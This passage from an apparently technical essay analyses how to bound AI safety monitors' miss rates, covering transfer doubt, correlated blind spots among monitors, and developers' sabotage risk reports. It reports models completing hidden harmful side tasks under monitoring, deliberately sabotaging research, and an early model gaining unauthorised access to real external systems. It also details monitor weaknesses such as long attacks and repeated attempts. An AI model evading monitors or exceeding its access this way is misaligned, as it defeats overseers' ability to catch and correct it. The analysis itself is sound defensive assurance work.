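With a 10% doubt about transfer, the overall bound is then about 11% without a cap and 3.5% with a cap of 25%. Sampling doubt therefore adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to each original figure. The calculation treats confidence levels as probabilities, which is roughly right for someone who initially considered all miss rates equally likely. Someone who expected a poor monitor would need a higher figure.

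### Test profiles and operational profiles

Doubt about transfer is often partly about the mix of cases, and developers can handle that part with a calculation. Reliability engineers call the probabilities of different demands in real use the operational profile. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that a proper statistical test has to match this profile. Bishop and Povyakalo ask what a test with no failures still shows if the tester got those probabilities wrong.

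They divide demands into classes. Let nᵢ be the number of tests in class i, qᵢ the unknown failure rate in that class and pᵢ the share of real demands that belong to it. The expected number of failures in the whole test is the sum of nᵢqᵢ. If that sum were above about 3, a test without failures would have less than a 5% chance of happening, so the clean result limits the sum to 3. In the worst case, all of this allowance belongs to the class that is most common in use relative to its number of tests. This gives

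failure rate in use ≤ 3 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

at 95% confidence. If the test mix matches real use, the formula reduces to the familiar 3/n. Otherwise the bound grows by the largest ratio of a class's share in use to its share in the test, which is the density-ratio bound again, now with sampling error included.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's numerical example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five classes of demand, but only six of those tests come from the rarest class. If real demands have the same mix of classes as the tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, their formula gives a bound of 5.1%. The exact bound is 4.0%, because six tests without a failure allow a failure rate of up to 39% in that class, and 10.2% of 39% is 4.0%. An older formula, which they reject, would have given 0.2%, about a twentieth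 of the exact bound.

It takes only 300 more clean tests in the rare class to bring the bound down to 0.22%. Running 300 more in each of the five classes restores the original 0.1%, even if the share of any class is ten percentage points higher than expected. Likewise, if a monitor has been tested on thousands of short prompts but only six long ones, the developer should run the next 300 tests on long prompts.

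Like reweighting, the bound holds only if the classes cover every real demand and the failure rates within them carry over to use. For a monitor, the doubt x should apply to these assumptions. If the profile-adjusted rate is 4% and the assessor has a 10% doubt that rates within the classes transfer, the expected miss rate is at most 13.6%. After the 300 extra tests it is at most 10.2%. Further tests cannot lower this bound below 10%, so any larger improvement has to come from a better transfer argument.

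### Several beliefs, and tests with misses

A single statement of confidence leaves out much of what an assessor knows, and most monitors miss something in testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) allow for failures in the test and let the assessor divide the possible failure rates into any number of intervals, with a probability for each, as in the calculation with 1% and 2.3%. They prove that the worst prior concentrates each interval's probability at a single point, and give equations for finding those points. An assessor can use the points to calculate the lowest probability that the software will handle a given number of future demands without failure.

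If the assessor states only 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, one failure among thousands of successes in the test reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero. The worst prior consistent with that statement places the 90% on a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure disproves. All the belief then moves to rates above 1%, and the assessor's statement doesn't exclude rates close to 100%. To avoid this, the assessor needs to divide the possible failure rates into at least three intervals and have evidence that the system is very good but not perfect.

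Caution of this kind requires many more tests. An assessor who starts with a uniform prior, treating all failure rates as equally likely, needs 4,602 tests without failure to show with about 99% probability that software will handle the next 46 demands. With conservative three-interval priors, each consistent with the uniform prior, the assessor needs between about 39,000 and 47,000. After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 with the uniform prior and to between about 52,000 and 63,000 with the conservative ones.

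Salako and Muhammad also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular question. For example, the prior that gives the lowest chance of surviving the next 46 demands may not give the highest expected failure rate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) shows that attempts to use coarse failure records conservatively can also lead to optimistic claims.

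Their model assumes that successive demands are independent and have the same failure probability. It therefore gives a better estimate of the miss rate under P, but doesn't measure how much of that estimate carries over to Q. Salako and colleagues had treated transfer directly, as the probability that a system is no worse in a new environment than in the old one. In their example, the maker of a self-driving car with no fatalities in one city wants to use it in another. The maker is 95% confident that the second city is no harder than the first, and 90% confident that the car meets a strict engineering goal in each city.

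At first, more fatality-free miles in the first city increase confidence in the car's safety in the second. In one analysis, this benefit peaks at about 460 million miles, after which further fatality-free miles reduce confidence. This happens because the stated beliefs allow for a car that is nearly perfect in the first city but inadequate in the second, and a very long fatality-free record makes such a car more likely relative to one that is merely good in both.

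A perfect test record can raise a monitor's expected miss rate in use, because it can be evidence that the tests were too easy. Suppose an assessor gives a 95% probability that the monitor misses 0.5% of harmful cases in both testing and use, and a 5% probability that the staged test cases are so easy that it misses none of them but misses 30% of real cases. The expected miss rate in use is then about 2%. If the monitor catches all 300 staged cases, a result with a 22% chance under the first possibility and certain under the second, the probability of the second rises to 19% and the expected miss rate to about 6%. If it catches all of 1,000 staged cases, the probability of the second rises to 89%.

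The effect is weaker if the assessor can also defend some belief that the monitor is nearly perfect in both settings. But the example shows that x in the formula has to be the assessor's doubt after seeing the test result. The assessor can't fix it at 10% beforehand, because a perfect score on a large test is a reason to check whether the test was too easy.

### Grading indirect evidence

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they must advise on patients, treatments or outcomes that the available trials did not study. Many guideline panels use GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and the panel can lower it for five reasons: risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, signs of unpublished studies, and indirectness. Evidence is indirect when it comes from studies of a somewhat different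 question from the panel's. The panel usually lowers the rating by one level for serious indirectness and by two for very serious indirectness.

GRADE distinguishes four sources of indirectness, and each has a counterpart in the testing of monitors.

| Source | Medical example | Counterpart for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Trials in adults, used for advice about children | Staged transcripts, used for a claim about real misuse |
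| Intervention | A higher dose than doctors prescribe | A different alarm threshold or conversation format from the one in use |
| Outcome | Bone density measured instead of fractures | Labels for working attack code, used for a claim about substantial help to attackers |
| Comparison | Two drugs each compared with a placebo, but not with each other | Two monitors tested on different sets of attacks |

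The panel should lower the grade only if it has some reason to think that a difference would change the effect of the treatment. Trials from one country may apply in another if the disease and the care are the same. A scale for monitors would need the same rule, because staged and real transcripts always differ in some way. Different names in the transcripts should not lower the grade. A difference in length might lower it by two levels, because some of Kramár and colleagues' probes did well on short attacks but missed most long ones.

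Suppose the 300 clean transcripts are short and come from a red team, but the safety case claims that the monitor works in sessions of any length. An assessor might start at high, then take off one level because real attackers may write differently from the red team and two because nobody tested long sessions, which leaves a grade of very low. If the developer restricted the claim to short sessions and enforced a length limit, the two-level deduction would no longer apply and the grade would be moderate. The grade depends on the claim as well as the test, so a developer can sometimes raise it by narrowing the claim.

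For such a scale to be informative, the assessor would have to state which differences between P and Q matter, why each might raise the miss rate, and what evidence there is about its effect. Another assessor could then dispute a particular step. This is harder if the assessor states only "10% doubt", because that figure may reflect quite different worries.

A grade leaves the measured rate unchanged, so the safety case would report a miss rate of at most 1%, with moderate certainty. GRADE panels also keep certainty separate from the strength of their recommendation, since they may recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the alternative is worse. A developer's decision-makers could likewise choose to use a monitor on weak evidence if it costs little and adds to other safeguards. But a grade can't be used in a calculation, and some safety cases have numerical targets. In an illustrative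 safety case by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if it amounts to at least a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. To check a risk against a target like this, developers need a miss rate they can use in a calculation, and converting "moderate" into a 10% doubt brings back the difficulties of choosing the number.

### Objections to quantified confidence

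Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), wrote the most thorough criticism of such numbers. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* examines twelve techniques for calculating confidence in the conclusion of a safety argument. The inventors had usually supported each technique with one worked example that gave a plausible result, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. Graydon and Holloway altered such examples, often to extremes, and looked for implausible results.

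Bloomfield and Rushby recount one of these counterexamples, in which confidence that a small argument's list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In another, a technique that averages the confidence in separate claims gave 72.5% for two claims at 95% and 50%. Replacing the first claim with ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, raised the average to 90.9%, although confidence in the second claim was still 50%.

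The x + y − xy bound passes the first kind of test. As the doubt about transfer rises from zero to 100%, the bound rises from 1% to 100%, or to the cap if there is one. It is also proven, so the expected miss rate can't exceed it if the inputs are right. The proof doesn't show that the inputs are right, so Graydon and Holloway's demand for evidence that a technique gives trustworthy results in practice still applies to how assessors choose x.

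The obvious evidence would be a record of how often earlier monitors, supported by arguments of similar quality, had miss rates in use no higher than claimed. If transfer had failed in 2 of 20 comparable cases, the observed failure rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%. Supporting a doubt of 1%, which the uncapped bound needs in order to reach 2%, would take roughly 300 comparable cases without a failure at the same confidence level. A developer seems unlikely to have such a record, so a stated doubt of 1% deserves suspicion unless there is a very specific reason for it.

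Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, took part of a published argument that an AI system could not cause serious harm through cyberattacks, and calculated the confidence in its conclusion from the confidence in its seven components. One method multiplies the probabilities, which assumes independence, and the other adds up the doubts, which gives a more cautious result. Both required about 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% overall. With more ordinary illustrative values, multiplying the probabilities gave 20% overall confidence and adding up the doubts gave zero.

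The same arithmetic applies to a transfer argument. If transfer depends on seven independent conditions, such as the right labels, a suitable range of lengths and the absence of staging traces, then 90% overall confidence requires about 98.5% confidence in each condition, and 99% requires about 99.86%. An assessor who is 95% confident in each condition has about 70% confidence overall.

Barrett and colleagues point out that both methods perversely give a lower score to a more thorough argument, one with more of its assumptions written down. An assessor who lists three conditions may report less doubt than one who lists seven, only because the first left four out. Bloomfield and Rushby, who had proposed both methods, no longer recommend them for general use. Their new rules depend on why an argument has several parts. For instance, they take a weighted average of confidence across parts that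 cover separate hazards, while independent lines of evidence for the same claim can raise confidence above that of any single line. They still multiply by the confidence in a side-claim that the whole step depends on. Premise 2, that P resembles Q in everything that matters to the monitor, is a side-claim of this kind, so the new rules don't reduce the effect of doubts about it.

To make estimates more reproducible, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method with language models in place of experts. In the Delphi method, experts usually give estimates over several rounds and revise them after reading each other's reasons. Using models makes the reasoning easier to inspect and the exercise easier to repeat, but it doesn't establish whether claims to which the models assign 90% turn out true nine times in ten. Checking that for transfer would require the same missing record.

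Grades avoid some of these objections, because nobody can mistake "moderate" for a measured frequency, but they have other problems. If each difference between P and Q lowers the grade by one level, an assessor who splits "the attackers write differently" into vocabulary and style will lower it by two levels, while a colleague who counts it as one difference will lower it by one. Graydon and Holloway found the same arbitrariness in averages, and the assessor can avoid it only by judging the differences together. People can also agree on a word while meaning different things by it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials understood "fair chance" differently. As an example of numbers misleading people, they cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on low numerical estimates of risk despite engineers' serious concerns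 about seals in cold weather.

On balance, the number is more useful as a check than as a measurement. The formula shows, for example, that an assessor who accepts a 10% doubt and no cap can't consistently claim a 2% expected miss rate. A reader who distrusts the 10% can replace it with 5% or 20% and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the developer knows that the decision depends on a judgement with hardly any track record.

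### Answering defeaters before weighing

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, then search for defeaters, and only then put a number on their confidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) distinguishes two types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as an incident in which the monitor missed a long series of attacks. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. An example is the discovery of formatting tags in all the staged transcripts used to test the monitor.

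The method requires indefeasibility, meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment. Under the rules that Barrett and colleagues describe, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the conclusion that the system is safe. High confidence elsewhere in the argument can't compensate. Bloomfield and Rushby answer most of the counterexamples this way. For example, nobody would accept a list of hazards as complete with only 0.01% confidence that it was, so the argument would fail before anyone calculated a score.

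Under this standard, a developer can't deal with the formatting tags by raising x from 10% to 12%. The developer has to remove the tags and run the monitor again, which takes little time and settles the question. Likewise, if a feasible test could resolve any other defeater, the developer has to run it rather than substitute a probability or a grade noting that the test wasn't run.

Some doubts remain even after the developer has run every feasible test. Assurance 2.0 lets the developer accept them as residual only after showing that the risk they pose is negligible. A 10% chance that the main monitor fails in use would rarely meet that condition. If the method were applied strictly, many safety cases that claim a 1% miss rate based on staged tests would therefore fail, even if their developers stated the doubt honestly.

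The developer can respond by changing the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish confidence in an argument, which assessors estimate from outside, from a probability that is part of the claim itself. If the developer claims that the monitor misses at most 1% of harmful cases and is 90% confident of this, a large doubt remains outside the argument. The developer can include that doubt in the claim by stating instead that the expected miss rate is at most 11%, which follows from the bound x + y − xy with x = 1% and y = 10%. The developer must then defend the 10% as a premise of the safety case, and reviewers may attack it. Whether 11% is good enough depends on the rest of the safety case, but the claim no longer goes beyond the evidence.

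The developer's staff are badly placed to choose the transfer premise. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people whose explicit goal is to find flaws examine the safety case, first inside the company and then outside it. They compare this to a trial, in which the opposing biases of defence and prosecution partly cancel out. These reviewers could propose their own values for x and c, and the developer could report in the safety case whether the system would still be acceptable with the less favourable values.

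Developers often rely on monitoring because they can't foresee every form of harm, and Barrett and colleagues have no full answer for assessing the risk from unforeseen harms. In the cyber argument they studied, the plan was to watch for new kinds of attack after release and take the system offline if one appeared. Anyone who doubts that the monitoring would detect an attack in time needs to assess the resulting risk, but nobody can estimate the severity or likelihood of an attack that nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest placing more weight on resilience, which means arguing that the harm would stay within limits even if the monitoring failed.

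## Repeated attempts, several monitors and shared blind spots

Multiplying miss rates together is correct only if the misses are independent. Two arguments for low risk depend on this. A developer whose monitor misses 20% of harmful actions might argue that the risk is still tiny because serious harm often takes many steps and the monitor has to catch only one of them. Anthropic has used this argument about multiple steps in its risk reports. A developer can also run several monitors and argue that they are unlikely to miss the same case. If there is a blind spot, a kind of case that nearly always goes unflagged, multiplying the miss rates can give a figure that is far too low.

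### Ten attempts at a 20% miss rate

Suppose an AI system must take ten harmful actions to sabotage a project, and the monitor misses 20% of such actions. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses all ten is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

Now suppose that in 5% of situations the monitor misses everything, perhaps because the project uses an unfamiliar programming language. For the average to stay at 20%, the miss rate in the other 95% of situations must be 0.15/0.95, or 15.8%. The probability that the monitor misses all ten actions is then

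0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.158^10 ≈ 5%.

This is almost 500,000 times the figure for independent misses, yet a test on single actions drawn at random would find a 20% miss rate in both cases. Requiring ten more actions would barely lower the 5%, because each miss makes it more likely that the situation is one of the hopeless ones. The chance that the monitor misses the next action is 37% after one miss, 73% after two and 94% after three.

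Let M be the monitor's miss rate in a given situation. If misses within a situation are independent, the probability of missing all k actions is the average of M^k over situations. This can't exceed the average of M, which is 20% here, and it equals 20% if the monitor misses everything in a fifth of situations and nothing in the rest. So with an average miss rate of 20%, the probability of missing all k actions could be anywhere from one in ten million to one in five.

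Whether a monitor misses an action can also depend on whether it missed the one before. For example, a monitor that has accepted one step of a plan may be more likely to accept the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which a failure is followed by another with a fixed probability. Under this model, a monitor that misses 20% of actions overall but 80% of those that follow a miss would miss ten in a row with probability 0.2 × 0.8^9, or 2.7%.

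*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which Ammann and Knight slightly changed inputs that had made a program fail, then ran the program again. Its chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

The many-steps argument also depends on one alarm stopping the whole project in time. If a single missed action is enough to cause harm and the adversary can keep trying after an alarm, repetition helps the adversary. If the monitor independently misses each attempt with 20% probability, at least one of ten attempts gets through 89% of the time.

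### Two monitors and the difficulty of cases

Engineers have studied the corresponding problem for programs. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program to the same specification, in the hope that the programs will have different faults. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why such programs tend to fail together even if the teams never communicate.

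Applied to monitors, their model works as follows. Imagine all the monitors that developers might build by a given method, and let θ(x) be the share of them that miss case x. This share measures how difficult the case is. Two monitors chosen independently from this population both miss case x with probability θ(x)². Writing E for the average over harmful cases,

joint miss rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

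The squared average is the figure for independent misses. The variance of the difficulty is zero if every case is equally difficult and positive otherwise. The table applies the formula to two monitors that each miss 5% of harmful cases.

| How difficulty varies | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Every case has a 5% chance of being missed | 0.25% |
| A tenth of cases have a 41% chance, the rest 1% | 1.69% |
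| Monitors always miss 5% of cases and never miss the rest | 5% |

In the middle row, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4², which adds 1.44 percentage points to the 0.25%. A case that one monitor has missed is probably difficult, so the other monitor misses it 34% of the time instead of 5%. In the bottom row, the second monitor adds nothing.

Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.37%. No program fails on the most common input, which makes up 99% of use, so all the failures fall within the remaining 1%.

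Adding more programs helps less than it would if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if failures were independent, but takes seventeen in their model. Extra programs can even make the vote less reliable if most of the population fails on some inputs, because the majority is then usually wrong on those inputs.

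The same applies to monitors. Suppose that each of three monitors misses 60% of a certain kind of attack, and that their misses are independent within that kind. A majority vote misses 65% of these attacks, which is more than a single monitor misses. If one alarm is enough to flag a case, the three together miss 22%, but they may produce up to three times as many false alarms as one monitor.

### Programs written by people and by AI

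Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. As Littlewood and colleagues describe the experiment, 27 separately written programs each processed a million test cases, and simultaneous failures were far more common than independence predicted. Voting groups of three programs were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average benefit doesn't establish how reliable a particular group is.

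Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification for a missile-launch decision program to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed initial screening. In a million random tests, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

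Many of the programs calculated the circle through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes smaller. Using different languages often didn't prevent shared failures. Of 146 pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting among three programs reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and voting mainly protected against programs like it. At the 95th percentile, the failure rate was 429 per million for single programs and 419 for groups of three. Extra monitors may likewise protect a developer against an unusually bad monitor but do little about the cases that most monitors miss.

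### Monitors built to differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so

joint miss rate = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if each method does best where the other does worst, and the joint miss rate is then lower than under independence. Suppose half of harmful cases involve code. Monitor A misses 9% of the code cases and 1% of the others, while monitor B does the reverse. Each misses 5% overall, but together they miss only 0.09%, compared with 0.25% under independence.

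Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They report that it was positive in the Knight–Leveson experiment and negative in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately inserted faults. Even when the covariance is positive, a pair built by different methods is expected to do at least as well as a pair built by one method, provided the individual failure rates are equal. But if the unusual method is much less accurate, the gain from diversity may not offset the lost accuracy.

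Pairing a probe with a language model that reads the text is a natural way to force diversity, because the two monitors use different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues discuss a similar practice in industrial plants, where two safety systems measure different physical quantities. This reduces the risk that both sensors fail together, but the designers may still make related mistakes in the software that processes the readings. A probe and a language model can likewise share a weakness if developers trained or tuned both on the same labelled transcripts.

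### How distribution shift creates shared misses

Two monitors whose misses are independent under the validation distribution P can still miss the same cases under the deployment distribution Q. Suppose each independently misses 5% of test cases, so both miss 0.25%. In deployment, 5% of harmful cases are of a kind absent from P, and both monitors miss all of these. Each monitor's miss rate then roughly doubles, to 9.75%, but the joint miss rate rises 21-fold, to 5.24%. A larger test sample from P would not reveal this shared weakness.

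In an extreme example from the experiment by Kramár and colleagues, two probes did well on short attacks but missed 99% and 88% of long ones, so they jointly missed at least 87%. Adding the probe that missed 5% of long attacks would have cut the joint miss rate to at most 5%, but the results on short attacks gave no reason to choose it.

Sharing a test set can also give monitors the same blind spots. If two teams improve their monitors until both pass the same 300 transcripts, neither team has any reason to correct a weakness that the transcripts don't reveal. If those transcripts contain accidental formatting tags, both monitors may rely on the tags and fail together on real cases without them.

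Monitors may also share a base model, or have base models trained on overlapping data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes. But part of the correlation probably comes from the measure itself. If two forecasters both give an unpredictable event a 50% chance, their errors are identical whatever happens, though neither has made a mistake.

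*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, and using a different architecture may not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that more accurate models agree more on wrong answers. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

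None of these three studies tested monitors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) comes somewhat closer because it includes language models fine-tuned to classify text, such as financial news. Correlated errors were more widespread among these language models than among the image classifiers in the same study. The evidence doesn't give a correlation that a developer could use for a pair of monitors, but it does make zero correlation a poor default assumption.

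Even a weak correlation matters when miss rates are low. If two monitors each miss 5% of cases and the correlation between their misses is 0.1, the joint miss rate is

0.05² + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73%,

nearly three times the figure for independent misses. A test of 300 cases would find no joint misses 11% of the time at this rate, so a clean result would not rule it out.

### Clean tests that may depend on one another

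Dependence between test cases can also weaken the measurement of a single monitor's miss rate, for example when 300 transcripts are rewordings of ten scenarios. Assessors often don't know whether their tests are independent, so Salako and Zhao add doubt about independence to conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the worst prior compatible with an assessor's stated beliefs.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives a numerical example in which software that can't be assumed fault-free passes 100,000 tests without failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0047% at 99% confidence. If the assessor has a 0.35% doubt about independence and thinks the tests might be positively correlated, the bound rises to 10%, about 2,000 times as high.

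If test results are perfectly correlated, software either passes every test or fails every test, so software with a 10% failure rate passes them all 90% of the time. Very good software, with a failure rate of one in 100,000, passes 100,000 independent tests only 37% of the time. A clean record is therefore evidence for the pessimistic explanation, that the software is worse and its test results are correlated, so even a small initial suspicion of this becomes important.

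Their method also applies to monitors. Suppose that before testing, an assessor is 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.1%, and sees a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. After 300 tests without a miss, the assessor can be at least 93% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. After 3,000 tests without a miss, this lower bound falls to 47%. If the assessor had ruled out positive correlation, it would be 99% after 300 tests and almost 100% after 3,000.

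In Salako and Zhao's examples, guaranteed confidence again rises at first, peaks and then falls towards zero. Doubt about negative correlation made practically no difference. The decline doesn't occur if the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults, but confidence still has a ceiling. With a 70% initial belief in perfection and a 5% doubt about correlation, the ceiling is about 93%. Few assessors could defend a 70% belief that a monitor for language is perfect.

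A few isolated failures can help, because they rule out perfect correlation. If initial beliefs are strong enough and many more successes follow, confidence can then approach certainty. A monitor that misses a few cases in a large test may therefore be better supported than one with a perfect score. Its misses also show that the test can produce a miss and that the labels can reveal it.

### Evidence for independence, and what to assume without it

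To support the many-steps argument, a developer can test the monitor on whole attempts at harm instead of single actions. Littlewood and colleagues recommend a similar approach for control systems, treating an entire mission, such as a flight, as one test. If the monitor flags at least one action in time in each of 300 independent attempts, the upper bound on its probability of missing a whole attempt is 1% at 95% confidence, however much the actions within an attempt depend on one another. Supporting a bound of one in ten million at the same confidence would take about 30 million attempts. The staged attempts must also resemble real ones, so the result still needs a transfer argument.

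For several monitors, the corresponding evidence is the number of harmful cases that all of them miss. To count these, the developer has to run the monitors on the same cases, preferably from sources that nobody used to train or tune any of them. Different company names or prompts are not enough to show that the monitors miss different cases. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), which concerns groups of AI systems that check one another's decisions, argues for measuring how strongly their errors concentrate on the same wrong result. The developer should also explain why cases that are hard for one monitor would be easier for another, and test that explanation on the kinds of cases where it seems most likely to fail.

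If the developer has only each monitor's separate miss rate for each kind of case, Littlewood and colleagues offer a lower limit on the joint miss rate it may claim. The developer multiplies the monitors' miss rates together for each kind, then averages the products, weighted by how common each kind is. In the middle row of the earlier table, this gives 1.69%. Misses within each kind are usually positively correlated too, so the true joint rate is probably higher. The calculation can therefore show that a claim of 0.25% is too optimistic, but not that a claim of 1.69% is safe.

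Without evidence about how misses depend on each other, a safety case should treat ten actions as one and several monitors as the best single monitor. This is the most cautious assumption, because the probability that every check fails can't exceed the probability that a given check fails. The miss rate used for that one action or monitor must already include the discount for transfer. The earlier bound of 10.9%, which came from a 10% doubt about transfer, is therefore the same for ten actions as for one.

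A developer can make a stronger claim by defending an upper limit on the size of the shared blind spot. Suppose at most 2% of harmful cases are of kinds that both monitors miss, and each monitor independently misses 5% of the rest. The joint miss rate is then at most 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025, or about 2.2%. Most of this comes from the 2%, so reviewers should concentrate on the evidence for that figure.

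Extra monitors can be worth running even if the safety case does not rely on them. If any single alarm counts as a detection and the thresholds stay the same, adding a monitor can't raise the joint miss rate. Littlewood and colleagues note that Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, although their certification did not rely on it.

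## How developers' risk reports have counted monitor evidence

Since 2025, Anthropic has published reports on the risk that its own models might sabotage its work. In each one, it argues in part that monitoring would expose a model that tried. The earliest evidence for this came from tests of how well a model could hide what it was doing. Later, Anthropic tested the monitors themselves on staged transcripts, and in the summer of 2026 it found real incidents to compare with the staged results.

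### Tests of how well a model hides

In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not completely negligible. It used three staged tests. In SHADE-Arena, a simulated setting with software tools, the model gets a harmless main task and a harmful side task, which it must complete without a monitor catching it. When Opus 4 could reason in writing first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. The second test asked the model to do machine learning research badly on purpose while a weaker monitor watched. In most transcripts, the model either sabotaged the research obviously enough to be caught or did genuinely adequate work. In the last test, the model had to plan and carry out sabotage under patchy oversight, and it did extremely poorly in the conditions that Anthropic considers closest to real use.

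Anthropic used these results to support the claim that Opus 4 can't reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. This claim is about the model and provides little evidence of how good the monitor is. If a monitor catches 95% of clumsy attempts and 50% of skilled ones, testing it with a clumsy model gives a catch rate of 95%, which no longer holds once a model becomes more skilled. Anthropic also discounted its results because it was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability, and thought that better prompts might noticeably improve its performance. It did not specify the size of the discount. It also described its monitoring and security measures as incomplete, and relied on other evidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals.

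Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* gave nearly the same rating, "very low but not negligible", to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic staff were already using heavily for coding. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a side task while appearing to do only its main task. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 succeeded in only 18% of runs when a monitor could read its reasoning, and concluded that a similarly skilled model with a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught.

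The 18% figure alone doesn't support that conclusion. A run can fail because the monitor catches the model or because the model fails at the task, so 18% is not the monitor's miss rate. If Opus 4.6 had completed the side task in 30% of runs and done so unnoticed in 18%, the monitor would have missed 60% of the completed attempts. With an 18% chance of success per attempt, the model is almost certain to be caught only if it makes several attempts and their outcomes don't depend on a shared blind spot.

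In February, Anthropic also gave a reason to expect test results to carry over to deployment: Opus 4.6 resembled earlier models that the company had long experience with. In March, METR, which released the monitor-testing dataset described earlier, reviewed a separate Anthropic report on Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed with the report's rating but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

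An absence of known incidents is good evidence only if someone would have noticed an incident. In January 2026, two months before METR's review, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during a test, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. METR's statement about public use was still true, but the delay of about seven months suggests that a few weeks without a known incident should add little confidence.

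### The monitor tests of April 2026

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, contains much more direct evidence about monitors. Anthropic uses two monitors, both based on Opus 4.6, to check its staff's use of AI agents after the fact. One reads only the agent's reply, including its written reasoning. The other also reads the prompts that led to the reply. The table gives some of the results, using the newer version of the second monitor, which reasons before it answers.

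| Test cases | Monitor | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with three models trained to misbehave | Reply only | 3 of 3 |
| Reasoning from SHADE-Arena conversations selected for stealth | Reply only | 96% |
| Reasoning by a model told to play a misaligned character | Reply only | 72% |
| SHADE-Arena side-task attempts, with reasoning | Prompt and reply | 97% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench runs in which Mythos Preview achieved a harmful side objective | Prompt and reply | 93% of 69 |
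| MonitorBench Hard, a benchmark for monitors | Prompt and reply | 87% (20 cases, three runs each) |
| Real internal transcripts chosen for reckless or risky behaviour | Prompt and reply | 5 of 7 |

On ordinary internal traffic, the monitors flagged 1.2% and 1% of what they read.

Only the bottom row comes from real misbehaviour, and its sample is one of the smallest. With two misses in seven, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 66% at 95% confidence, compared with about 15% for the 69 Minimal-LinuxBench runs. When Anthropic changed the second monitor to reason first, the share flagged rose from 70% to 93% on Minimal-LinuxBench and from 92% to 100% on a set of synthetic transcripts. On the seven real transcripts, the number flagged fell from six to five. A difference of one transcript may be chance, but there is no sign in these seven that the improvement on staged cases carried over.

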